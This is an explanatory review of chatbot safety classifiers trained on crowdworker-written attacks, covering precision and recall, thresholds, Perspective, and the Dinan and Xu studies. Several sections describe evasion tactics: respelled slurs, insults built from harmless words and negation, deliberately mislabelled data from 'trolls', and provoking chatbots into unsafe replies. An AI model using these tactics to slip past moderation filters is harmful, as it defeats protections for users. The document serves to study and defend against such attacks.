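# Toxicity classifiers trained on adversarial crowdworker data and how robust they are

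## What a chatbot safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A chatbot safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of conversation is unsafe, so that the software around the chatbot can block the message, replace it or pass it to a person. Early classifiers mainly detected toxicity, meaning offensive or hateful language, and were trained on comments that people had posted online. Since 2019, researchers have also used messages and conversations that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, wrote to make a classifier or chatbot fail. Training on such data might make a classifier hard to fool in general, or only in the ways the crowdworkers tried, and researchers need to count errors carefully to tell which.

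### From a message to a decision

A safety classifier's input can be a single message or a message together with the earlier turns of the conversation. In *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gave their classifier only the text of a comment, without the author's record or the surrounding thread. This made it easy for editors and journalists to probe the model by typing in examples. But some messages are harmful only in context, such as a cheerful yes to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* to argue that a dialogue classifier needs the earlier turns as well as the reply.

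The classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone has to pick a threshold above which the text counts as unsafe. In the commenting tool Talk, for example, the default threshold is 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version still scores above 0.8, the tool holds it for a human moderator.

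The 0.8 threshold is arbitrary. In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) used 19,906 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection with toxicity scores. When they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of openings labelled toxic fell from 35.6% to 12.4%.

For most classifiers, it is safer to treat the score as a ranking, though people often read it as a probability, and to set the threshold on labelled messages like the ones the system will receive. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of scores from Perspective, the toxicity service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which is that 0.7 means 7 in 10 readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They point out that Jigsaw's technical documentation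 describes scores normalised against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, which resembles no real comment section. The 7-in-10 reading fits the Wikipedia classifier better, because Wulczyn and colleagues trained it directly on the fraction of raters who had called each comment an attack.

### Before the chatbot and after it

A developer can put a classifier on the user's message, the bot's reply, or both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls the first job prompt moderation, which means judging whether the request is unsafe, and the second response moderation, which means judging whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The two verdicts can differ, for example when a chatbot politely declines a hateful request, because the request is unsafe but the reply is safe. The output format in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accordingly has separate verdicts for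 the user and the assistant.

Developers choose separately how the chatbot responds to a flag. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) screened both the user's messages and the chatbot's, and tested two substitutes for the normal reply: a fixed, non-committal sentence, and a change of subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. Either substitute disrupts an innocent conversation when the flag is a false alarm. If the classifier misses toxic language, that language gets through.

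A filter may also look for harms other than toxicity. Today's guard models, which are safety classifiers built from large language models, cover a wider range. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such systems, uses 11 categories, including hate speech, cyber offences, self-harm, privacy, sexual content, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit, lists separate self-harm categories in Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure filter. The crowdworker data of 2019 and 2020 concern offensive language, so good results on them don't necessarily carry over to other harms, such as requests for help with a weapon.

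### Two kinds of error

A false negative is an unsafe message that the classifier passes. A false positive is a safe message that it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are unsafe. If the classifier flags 80 of the unsafe messages and 40 of the 900 safe ones, it raises 120 flags in total.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly unsafe, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score for the unsafe class is the harmonic mean of the two:

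F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / 1.467 ≈ 0.73

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program that flags every one of these messages has perfect recall but only 10% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right. In the example, it is 94% (80 unsafe messages caught plus 860 safe ones passed), which is only slightly better than the 90% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

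Dinan and colleagues compared two classifiers on Wikipedia comments, about 90% of which were safe. One was fastText, a simple model that averages word vectors, and the other used the pre-trained language model BERT. Their F1 scores were close when averaged over both classes and weighted by class size, at 94.8% and 96.7%, but on the unsafe class alone they were 71.4% and 83.4%. The weighted score mostly reflects how well a model recognises harmless comments, which is easy, so Dinan and colleagues preferred the unsafe-class F1.

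Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Yocam and colleagues report results for a scam text filter tested on 1,673 messages. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised 15 false alarms and missed 18 scams, while at 0.7 it raised 2 false alarms and missed 36 scams. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current guard models, where heavy reliance on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks people with a legitimate reason to mention a sensitive subject. Unlike a new threshold, better training can reduce both kinds of error at once.

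### When unsafe messages are rare

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe messages are. Suppose the same classifier still catches 80% of unsafe messages and flags 4.4% of safe ones (40 out of 900), but only 1,000 of a million messages are unsafe. It would flag 800 unsafe messages and 44,400 safe ones, so its precision would be about 1.8%.

| | 1,000 messages, 100 unsafe | 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 unsafe |
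|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 80 | 800 |
| Unsafe, passed | 20 | 200 |
| Safe, flagged | 40 | 44,400 |
| Safe, passed | 860 | 954,600 |
| Precision | 67% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Unsafe-class F1 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 96% |

The classifier hasn't changed at all, yet 98 of every 100 flags now fall on harmless messages. Accuracy has gone up.

Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% of the comments in a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.425, where the number of false positives equals the number of false negatives. At that threshold, the classifier flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, about one in 300, but more than a third of its flags were wrong because attacks were so rare. Precision and recall were both 63%.

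Research test sets contain a far higher share of unsafe messages than that. In many, about one message in ten is unsafe, so a precision figure from such a test can't be applied to a live chatbot without knowing how often its users write something unsafe. Recall and the false-positive rate apply better, but only if the chatbot receives messages similar to those in the test, which is no longer true once people start trying to get past the filter.

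### Wikipedia comments and Perspective

The one-in-ten ratio comes from how Wulczyn and colleagues built their dataset in a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Under 1% of the comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to train a classifier. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The combined set had 115,737 comments, of which 11.7% were attacks. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment.

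The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues call this in line with other studies of toxic behaviour. The finished classifier still predicted the majority view of ten raters better than the pooled opinion of three other raters did.

A later version of the data, Wikipedia Toxic Comments, was used in a public machine-learning competition in 2018. Its comments are divided into six kinds of toxicity and a non-toxic class. Dinan and colleagues merged the six kinds into a single "offensive" class and trained a BERT model on the result. The model reached 85% precision and 82% recall, and they used it as the starting point for their work with crowdworkers.

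Perspective grew out of the same collaboration and opened in 2017 as a free service that scored text sent in by any approved developer. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, but Hartmann and colleagues found researchers using the toxicity score to measure hate speech. The service also offers separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, among others. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

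Conversation AI, the research effort behind the service, was at first more cautious about it than many of its users were. On an early page, it advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and warned that they would miss patterns of toxicity that were not in their training data.

Perspective is in its last weeks. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, with no new requests for access after February 2026 and no direct help with migration. After it closes, nobody will be able to rerun studies that relied on its scores. Reruns were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite one rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

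### Why ordinary comments were not enough

Some users of a public chatbot deliberately try to get past its safety classifier, whereas people who lose their temper on a Wikipedia talk page generally don't. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter, and users set out to provoke it. Microsoft shut Tay down. Within two days of the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for the bot's offensive tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Dinan and colleagues cite the episode as one of their reasons for wanting classifiers that can withstand deliberate attack.

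Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues found weaknesses in Perspective almost as soon as it opened. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), they took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration site, all with scores between 79% and 91%. When they slightly changed how the abusive words were written, keeping them easily readable to a person, the scores dropped to between 2% and 20%. They also negated the original phrases so that each denied the insult, but these mostly harmless sentences still scored between 65% and 84%.

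Nine hand-picked phrases aren't enough to estimate how often an attack would succeed, and the model behind the service changed many times afterwards. But the two results together strongly suggest that the classifier responded largely to particular words and much less to what the sentence meant. A test on ordinary comments would hardly reveal this, because toxic comments usually contain those words and harmless ones usually don't. Hosseini and colleagues suggested adding altered phrases to the training data, though they doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. Dinan and colleagues instead asked people to find offensive messages that the classifier missed, and retrained it on them.

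### Hard messages and false labels

Asking the public to attack a classifier brings in two kinds of hostile behaviour that are easy to confuse. Adversarial raters write messages that are hard to classify and usually label them too, but they label them honestly. Dishonest raters deliberately give false labels, whether or not the messages are hard to classify. Some of the literature calls dishonest raters "trolls", but in everyday speech the word covers both kinds.

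In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe separately how hard each simulated user's messages are and what the user does to the labels. Their "helper" writes ordinary messages and labels them correctly. Their basic troll also writes ordinary messages but flips most of the labels. A "master troll" flips labels on hard messages, and a "gaslight troll" submits only hard, unsafe messages and marks every one of them safe. Their list doesn't include a user who writes hard messages and labels them correctly, which is what researchers pay crowdworkers to do.

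False labels were a concern from the beginning. Perspective let users suggest a better score for a comment, and Conversation AI said these suggestions helped the model improve. Hosseini and colleagues soon pointed out that someone could submit false scores until the model learned to accept particular phrases. It is also impossible to tell from the text alone who is lying, because an adversarial rater and a gaslight troll can submit the same abusive message, with the rater labelling it unsafe and the troll labelling it safe. If the message fools the current classifier, the classifier will also label it safe, in agreement with the troll.

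## Training on messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool the classifier

Dinan and colleagues took the name of their method, "build it, break it, fix it", from a software-security contest. They ran the cycle of attack and retraining three times, and by the third round the workers had far less success fooling the classifier. The classifier's robustness is harder to judge, because the measurement depends on which model each test message had to fool and on who wrote the harmless messages.

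### Forerunners in security and language research

In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), Ruef, Hicks and colleagues describe the original contest, which they ran three times in 2015. Teams had about two weeks to write a program to a published specification, such as a pair of programs that play a bank and its cash machine. Other teams then had about two weeks to look for bugs. Each bug report needed a test case that a reference program passed and the target program failed. The builders then repaired their programs, and the organisers counted all the test cases that one repair fixed as a single bug. In one contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. The reference program rejected 15,314 of them, and builders fixed another 2,252 with 375 repairs.

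A person has to judge whether a message is offensive, because no reference program can determine this. Retraining a neural network also differs from fixing a bug in a program, because nobody can identify the flaw that retraining removed. People can only check the new model by testing it on more messages.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to language processing but left out the repair phase. Breakers slightly changed a sentence from a supplied collection to make a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one identifiable way. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" might fool a sentiment classifier that treats "mad" as negative. Because the sentences in a pair differ so little, the cause of a failure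 is easy to identify. Dinan and colleagues restored the repair phase but did not collect pairs, so some of their results are hard to interpret.

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid crowdworkers up to 50 cents for each web page that a hate-speech classifier got badly wrong. The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its scores. At first, workers could report either kind of error. They mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed, so the researchers created a separate task for each kind of error. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong. Trusted judges had to confirm each error before a bonus became final.

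Dinan and colleagues name another closely related method, a training game from *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017) by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. In each round, 30 crowdworkers taught a dragon in a text adventure to follow commands. The researchers trained a separate dragon on each worker's examples, tested it on the other workers' examples, paid a bonus to the workers whose dragons did best, and pooled all the examples for the next round. Workers gained nothing from an example too strange for the dragon to learn from, whereas in the toxicity work they scored by fooling the model, whether or not it could learn much from the message.

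### Three rounds of attack

The first target model, A0, was the BERT classifier that Dinan and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia comments. BERT turns a text into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The researchers added a layer that uses the vector of a special opening token to classify the text as safe or offensive, then trained the whole network on the comments.

The researchers asked crowdworkers to "beat the system" by writing messages that the classifier marked safe but the workers considered offensive. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation" between people who had just met online. The researchers chose this everyday wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition, and they specified a stranger online to suggest a public forum. This sets a low bar, so a put-down that friends would laugh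 off can count as offensive, as can a remark that offends only people who know a particular custom.

A worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. The system showed the result after every message, so a worker who failed on the first try could use what they learned on the second. The points had no effect on pay. To keep the messages varied, workers also got a topic to write about half the time, from a list of 1,365 that included commuting and Gouda cheese.

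From the second round on, a message had to get past both A0 and the newest model. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the Wikipedia comments plus the attacks from every round so far.

| Round | Models to beat | Model trained afterwards | Workers' mean score (out of 5) | Messages that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | A1 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | A0 and A1 | A2 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
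| 3 | A0 and A2 | A3 | 1.6 | 18.3% |

A0 stayed the same throughout, so its results help check whether the scores fell because the workers were running out of ideas. It let through 74.3% of the messages in the first round, 75.8% in the second and 83.2% in the third, which suggests that the attacks were, if anything, getting harder to catch. The newer models still stopped more and more of them, and in the third round A2 caught 78% of the messages that A0 let through. These are the most persuasive figures in the paper, since the workers were writing new messages against a model they could probe. However, the figures include every message that workers tried, and the paper doesn't report anyone checking that the failed attempts were offensive.

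Requiring messages to fool A0 as well made almost no difference. In the second and third rounds, fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newer model but not A0.

Each round ended with 1,000 successful attacks. A classifier also needs harmless examples, and the researchers took these from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other by discussing their interests. Two crowdworkers independently approved each of these messages as safe. The researchers mixed in nine safe messages for every attack, to match the proportions in the Wikipedia data, and set aside 100 attacks and 900 safe messages from each round for testing.

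For comparison, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions, except that the messages did not have to fool a classifier. They mixed these with safe messages in the same proportion and trained three further models, S1 to S3, on the growing set. S3 was therefore trained on as many offensive crowdworker messages as A3, but only A3's had been required to fool a classifier.

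### How the language changed

Annotators who did not know which messages were which labelled 100 ordinary offensive messages and 100 attacks from the first round.

| Share of messages with | Ordinary offensive messages | First-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| A need for world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
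| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

The samples are small, and a gap like the one for sarcasm could easily be due to chance. Word counts over the full sets confirm the two main differences. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages but in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the attacks in rounds one to three. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and in 9.8% of the third-round attacks.

The workers had found by trial and error that the classifier relied on individual words, as Hosseini and colleagues found with Perspective. Insults built from harmless words therefore got through. Besides being harder to classify, the attacks contained a different mix of offences, which a model trained on them learns. Annotators put 60% of the ordinary messages under bullying but only 28% of the attacks, while 16% of the ordinary messages and 25% of the attacks were aimed at a protected group, such as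 a religion or ethnicity.

### Scores on the attacks

Dinan and colleagues compared the models by unsafe-class F1, here in percent:

| Test messages | A0 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
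| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| All attacks | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

A message entered the attack set only if A0 had passed it, so A0's recall and F1 on the set are both zero. A0 did stop about a quarter of what workers wrote in the first round, but the researchers didn't keep those messages. The same rule produces the zeros for A1 in the second round and A2 in the third. Describing the gain from training on attacks as a jump from 0 to 67.6 would therefore be very misleading.

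S3, the fairer comparison, scored 41.8. The published precision and recall imply that S3 caught 86 of the 300 test attacks and A3 caught 195. The gap is widest in the third round, where S3 caught 8 of 100 attacks and A3 caught 50.

A3 also raised more false alarms, flagging 82 of the 2,700 safe messages where S3 flagged 26. Some of this may come from the thresholds. Dinan and colleagues chose each model's threshold to get the best F1 on validation messages of its own kind, which were ordinary insults for S3 and attacks for A3. A model tuned on subtle attacks will tend to end up with a lower threshold. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models, because S3 already raised more false alarms than correct ones on the third-round set, and lowering its threshold would hardly have helped. But the comparison mixes the effect of the training messages with the effect of the threshold,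 and Dinan and colleagues don't separate the two.

The margins of error are also wide, because each round had only 100 attacks. A3's score of 50 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. That is easily precise enough to separate A3 from S3, but not to rank A2 and A3 on the second-round attacks, where they caught 57 and 59.

### More false alarms on Wikipedia

On the original Wikipedia test, recall rose from 81.5% for A0 to 86.1% for A3, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. In a test set of nearly 16,000 comments, that means A3 caught roughly 70 more offensive comments than A0 and flagged roughly 300 more harmless ones.

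S3 changed much less, with 82.2% precision and 82.0% recall, so the new crowdworker messages alone don't account for the loss. On the ordinary offensive messages, A3 also had higher recall than S3 (91.7% against 85.3%) and much lower precision (77.0% against 90.8%). Dinan and colleagues suggest that A3 had become too specialised in attacks. The higher recall and lower precision look at least partly like the effect of a lower threshold for calling a message offensive. If so, lowering the threshold could have achieved some of A3's extra recall without any new data.

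Another plausible cause is that the workers searched only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, never for harmless messages that it flagged. A3 learned from these attacks that negation and figures of speech can carry an insult, which could lead it to flag harmless sentences that use them. On a live service where offensive messages are rare, the extra false alarms would matter more than the F1 scores indicate.

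### Offence that depends on the conversation

A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss messages that are offensive only because of what came before them, no matter how much it is trained. In one conversation from the data, a speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the other replies that they need to follow their dream so as not to work in a gas station. The reply belittles the first speaker, but read alone it looks like an ordinary statement of ambition.

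Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies in a fourth round. Workers saw part of a ConvAI2 conversation and continued it with something offensive that had to get past A0 and A3, which were both trained to judge single messages. The workers' mean score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89, even though A3 was the best of the single-message models. The replies averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 in the third round, because part of their meaning came from the conversation.

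The size of the setback is uncertain. The researchers also report that 76.8% of the messages in this round got past both models, which doesn't fit the mean score of 2.89. Workers had two tries per point, so that score implies that at most about 41% of messages got through, assuming workers used their second try whenever the first failed. The two figures agree well for the first three rounds. In the fourth, both indicate a setback, but one of them must be measuring something else.

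In the repair phase, the researchers trained several types of model on the earlier data and these replies, adding nine safe replies for each of these. One version of each type took only the reply as input, and the other also took the conversation before it. The scores are F1 on the unsafe class, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Reply only | Reply and context |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
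| BERT, context and reply run together | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, context marked off from reply | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Context made fastText worse. It only averages word vectors, so a few lines of friendly chat outweigh a short reply. BERT improved with context, and it improved more when the reply was marked. The researchers marked it by adding a second vector to each token's own, with one value for tokens in the context and another for tokens in the reply. With both the conversation and the marking, F1 was 66.4, compared with 60.5 for the conversation alone and 59.0 for the marking alone. Both differences are well beyond the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of between 1 and 3 points.

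Other safety tools had the same blind spot. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) later built a dataset of replies that are unsafe because of what was said earlier in the conversation, and found that existing safety tools failed severely on it.

### A test made of attacks on earlier models

Dinan and colleagues conclude that their classifiers are more robust to attack. There is direct evidence for A1 and A2, because workers attacked both models and found them harder to fool than A0. Nobody attacked A3 with single messages. The fourth round changed the task to conversations, and the workers did better again. A3's score of 67.6 comes entirely from attacks on A0, A1 and A2, and A3 had trained on other messages from the same three rounds. The score measures how well A3 had learned to catch the kinds of messages that fooled earlier models, but workers attacking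 A3 would look for different weaknesses.

The table of scores shows how closely an attack set is tied to the classifier it targets. On the third-round attacks, A1 scores 32.1 and the newer A2 scores 0, although A2 beats A1 on both earlier rounds. Workers in the third round had to fool A2, not A1, so A2 misses every message in the set, while A1 catches 22 of the 100.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found signs of the same effect in other language tasks. They tested a range of models on two collections that people had written to fool particular target models, one on question answering and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The collections were harder for nearly every model, but they tended to lower the scores of the target models most. In the later rounds of the second collection, the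 target scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. They had only a few targets to compare and didn't draw firm conclusions from this comparison, but they advise against using the target model to measure how hard such a collection is.

Xu and colleagues later tested a classifier on attacks unlike those it was trained on. They trained a newer classifier on the same Wikipedia comments, ordinary insults and single-message attacks, starting from a model pre-trained on Reddit conversations. It scored 80.4 on the old attacks, well above A3, so better pre-training helped considerably even without new attacks to learn from. On messages from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot, it scored only 61.0, and the 2019 conversation classifier scored 48.3. About 36% of the messages in that test were offensive, so a program that flagged every message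 would have scored 53.

Dinan and colleagues released their data and models, and the attacks soon became a fixed benchmark. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023), for example, used them to evaluate new ways of building classifiers. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a good score in 2023 shows only that a classifier can catch messages that fooled BERT models in 2019. In a review of robustness research, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the belief that a fixed set of attacks represents safety as the field's top untested assumption.

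The alternative is to keep collecting attacks and retraining the classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* does this in weekly cycles, with four days for outside contributors to submit attacks and three days for retraining, because fixed benchmarks stop being informative once defenders adapt to them. Reporting scores on old and new attacks separately also helps. *RvB* (2026) did this for guardrails that an automated defender revised over four rounds against an automated attacker. Later guardrails did better on the attacks from every round. The share of new attacks they stopped rose from 0% to 45%, though more than half still got through.

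### Offensive and safe messages from different writers

The second doubt is that the models may have learned to recognise ConvAI2 rather than offensive language. In the crowdworker data, every offensive message came from someone trying to offend, and every safe one came from ConvAI2, where people were chatting about their hobbies. The two groups of writers may differ in topic, punctuation, length and many other features unrelated to offence, and a model could do well by relying on those differences.

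Evidence suggests that the single-message models did not rely entirely on this shortcut. A1 was trained on the same split between sources, yet workers in the second round got 31% of their messages past it. They would have got almost none through if A1 had simply learned to flag whatever didn't look like ConvAI2. S3 was also trained on this split and still missed most of the attacks. The Wikipedia comments in the training data also make the shortcut less useful, because their safe and offensive examples come from the same website.

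The conversation models have no such check, since no worker attacked them. Every offensive reply had got past A3, and the replies were supposed to draw much of their offence from the conversation. Yet a BERT model that read only the reply reached an F1 of 59.0, not very far below the 66.4 reached with context. Perhaps many of the replies were recognisably rude on their own and A3 missed it, or perhaps the model had learned how the attackers wrote. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so the 7.4-point gain from context is better evidence than either score alone.

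A guard model can get a respectable benchmark score while relying on a shortcut. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a model to classify a chatbot's replies as they appear, and it averaged an F1 of 72.8 on six benchmarks. They then tested it on pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because its classifications depended mostly on the prompt rather than the reply. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, so the later text had rarely been needed to classify them. After further training on 106,043 replies written around such failures, about half of them safe, the average F1 rose to 83.6 and false alarms fell by 38%.

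A similar test would have suited the 2019 data. The same crowdworkers could have written a harmless reply to each conversation alongside the offensive one, so that a classifier could not use the writer or the topic to tell the replies apart. They could also have looked for harmless messages that the classifier flagged, as Attenberg and colleagues had asked their own workers to do eight years earlier.

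## Training on conversations in which crowdworkers provoked the chatbot

People wrote every offensive message in the 2019 data, but a filter on a chatbot's replies has to judge machine-written text. For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) therefore asked crowdworkers to attack chatbots instead of classifiers. The paper, which Dinan co-wrote, is the published version of *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. The resulting filter stopped far more unsafe replies than the 2019 classifier and rarely interrupted ordinary chat, though nobody attacked the filter directly.

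### Provoking a chatbot

Each worker exchanged a total of 14 messages with a bot and tried to get an unsafe reply from it while keeping the conversation natural. After every reply, the worker guessed how much of the population would find it unsafe: nearly nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. Three other workers then labelled each message as safe or as one of four kinds of offence (hate speech, personal attack, profanity or other).

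A bot's reply counted as unsafe if at least half of all its raters marked it unsafe, or if the worker who provoked it thought that at least half the population would object. Xu and colleagues gave that worker extra weight because someone in a conversation usually pays closer attention than someone reading it afterwards. But this also lets the person trying to provoke an unsafe reply decide that they have succeeded. Krippendorff's alpha for the safe-or-unsafe labels was 0.53, a little higher than for the Wikipedia comments.

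The dataset has 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages, about 40% of which are offensive. Bots wrote a third of the offensive messages and workers wrote the rest, often because offensive messages were an effective way to provoke offensive replies. About a third of the bots' replies to offensive messages were offensive, compared with 12.9% of their replies to safe ones.

Most of the bots were versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, with or without safety measures. The researchers kept each full conversation, including the harmless replies, so a classifier can't do well on this data just by recognising which collection a message came from, as it might have with the 2019 data.

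### What made the workers successful

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate what made an unsafe message more likely, while allowing for differences between the bots. Their coefficients convert into the following changes in the odds:

| Predictor | Bot's reply unsafe, according to other raters | Bot's reply unsafe, according to the worker | Worker's own message unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
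| Each further message in the conversation | +15% | +15% | +12% |
| Each further task the worker had done | +4% | +3% | +8% |
| New instructions | +21% | +101% | −30% |
| Each task the worker would eventually complete | +6% | +11% | no clear effect |

Workers often began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers could already catch. The new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages and drew more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers, but rose by only about a fifth according to other raters. Perhaps the new instructions also made workers quicker to call a reply unsafe.

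The 15% increase per message compounds to roughly a fivefold increase in the odds between the second message and the fourteenth. Xu and colleagues think that workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to. That seems plausible, but some of the increase may have come from the workers' own messages, which also became more offensive as conversations went on, since offensive messages drew more offensive replies.

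Workers also improved from one task to the next, and those who went on to complete many tasks had already been unusually successful in their first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend giving specific instructions, making conversations long enough for a worker to find a strategy, and letting people repeat the task. Repetition makes collection more efficient, though it presumably also means that fewer people's ideas end up in the data.

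### Scores with and without the new conversations

The researchers trained classifiers on the earlier data, with or without the new conversations. The new test set has 2,598 messages. The scores are unsafe-class F1, in percent:

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary insults | 2019 attacks | New conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 conversation classifier | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
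| Newer classifier | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Larger version | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Larger version, plus machine-labelled chat | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Larger version, plus new conversations, one message at a time | 83.3 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Larger version, plus new conversations, with context | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

Training on the new conversations raised scores by about 20 points on the new test set and lowered them by one or two on the others. Using a larger model or adding messages labelled by an earlier classifier made almost no difference on the new test set.

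Some of the bots already used the newer classifier as a filter, so it had missed every offensive reply they produced. This counts against it in the comparison, as the 2019 rule did against A0. But judging by the counts for each bot, only about 520 of the roughly 31,000 offensive messages in the dataset were such replies, so this explains very little of the gap.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the match between training and test data, since no other classifier had trained on conversations like these. They also consider this classifier the most likely to succeed in real use, because its test set consists of people talking to bots. That ranking is reasonable, but the score of 80.8 is probably optimistic for any other setting, because the test conversations came from the same task and bots as the training conversations.

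Their other conclusion, that the adversarial part of the data matters most and the context less, is weaker. They base it on the classifier that saw one message at a time, which still scored 78.3. The comparison shows that context adds only 2.5 points. But the new data differ from the old in other ways too, since bots wrote half the messages, the labelling rule was new, and there were far more examples. Separating these effects would require a set of ordinary conversations with the same bots, labelled in the same way.

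Classifiers also did worse when given more or less context than in training. On validation data, one trained on single messages scored 76.6 on single messages and 66.5 on four at a time. One trained on four at a time scored 80.6 on four and 67.9 on one. When training and testing used the same number of messages, the score rose from 76.6 with one message to 80.0 with two, and longer contexts added almost nothing. Giving an existing classifier more of the conversation than it had in training may therefore make it worse.

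### The filter in use

Xu and colleagues then used the classifiers as filters on BlenderBot. If a filter flagged the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot instead gave a reply that changed the subject. This reply stayed in the conversation history so that the bot could respond sensibly to the user's next message.

For the main test, the researchers took 180 provoked conversations, 30 from each of six bots, and had every system write the next reply. Human raters judged the replies. The researchers also counted how often each filter triggered a change of subject when people chatted normally.

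| Filter on BlenderBot | Acceptable replies after provocation | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| 2019 conversation classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
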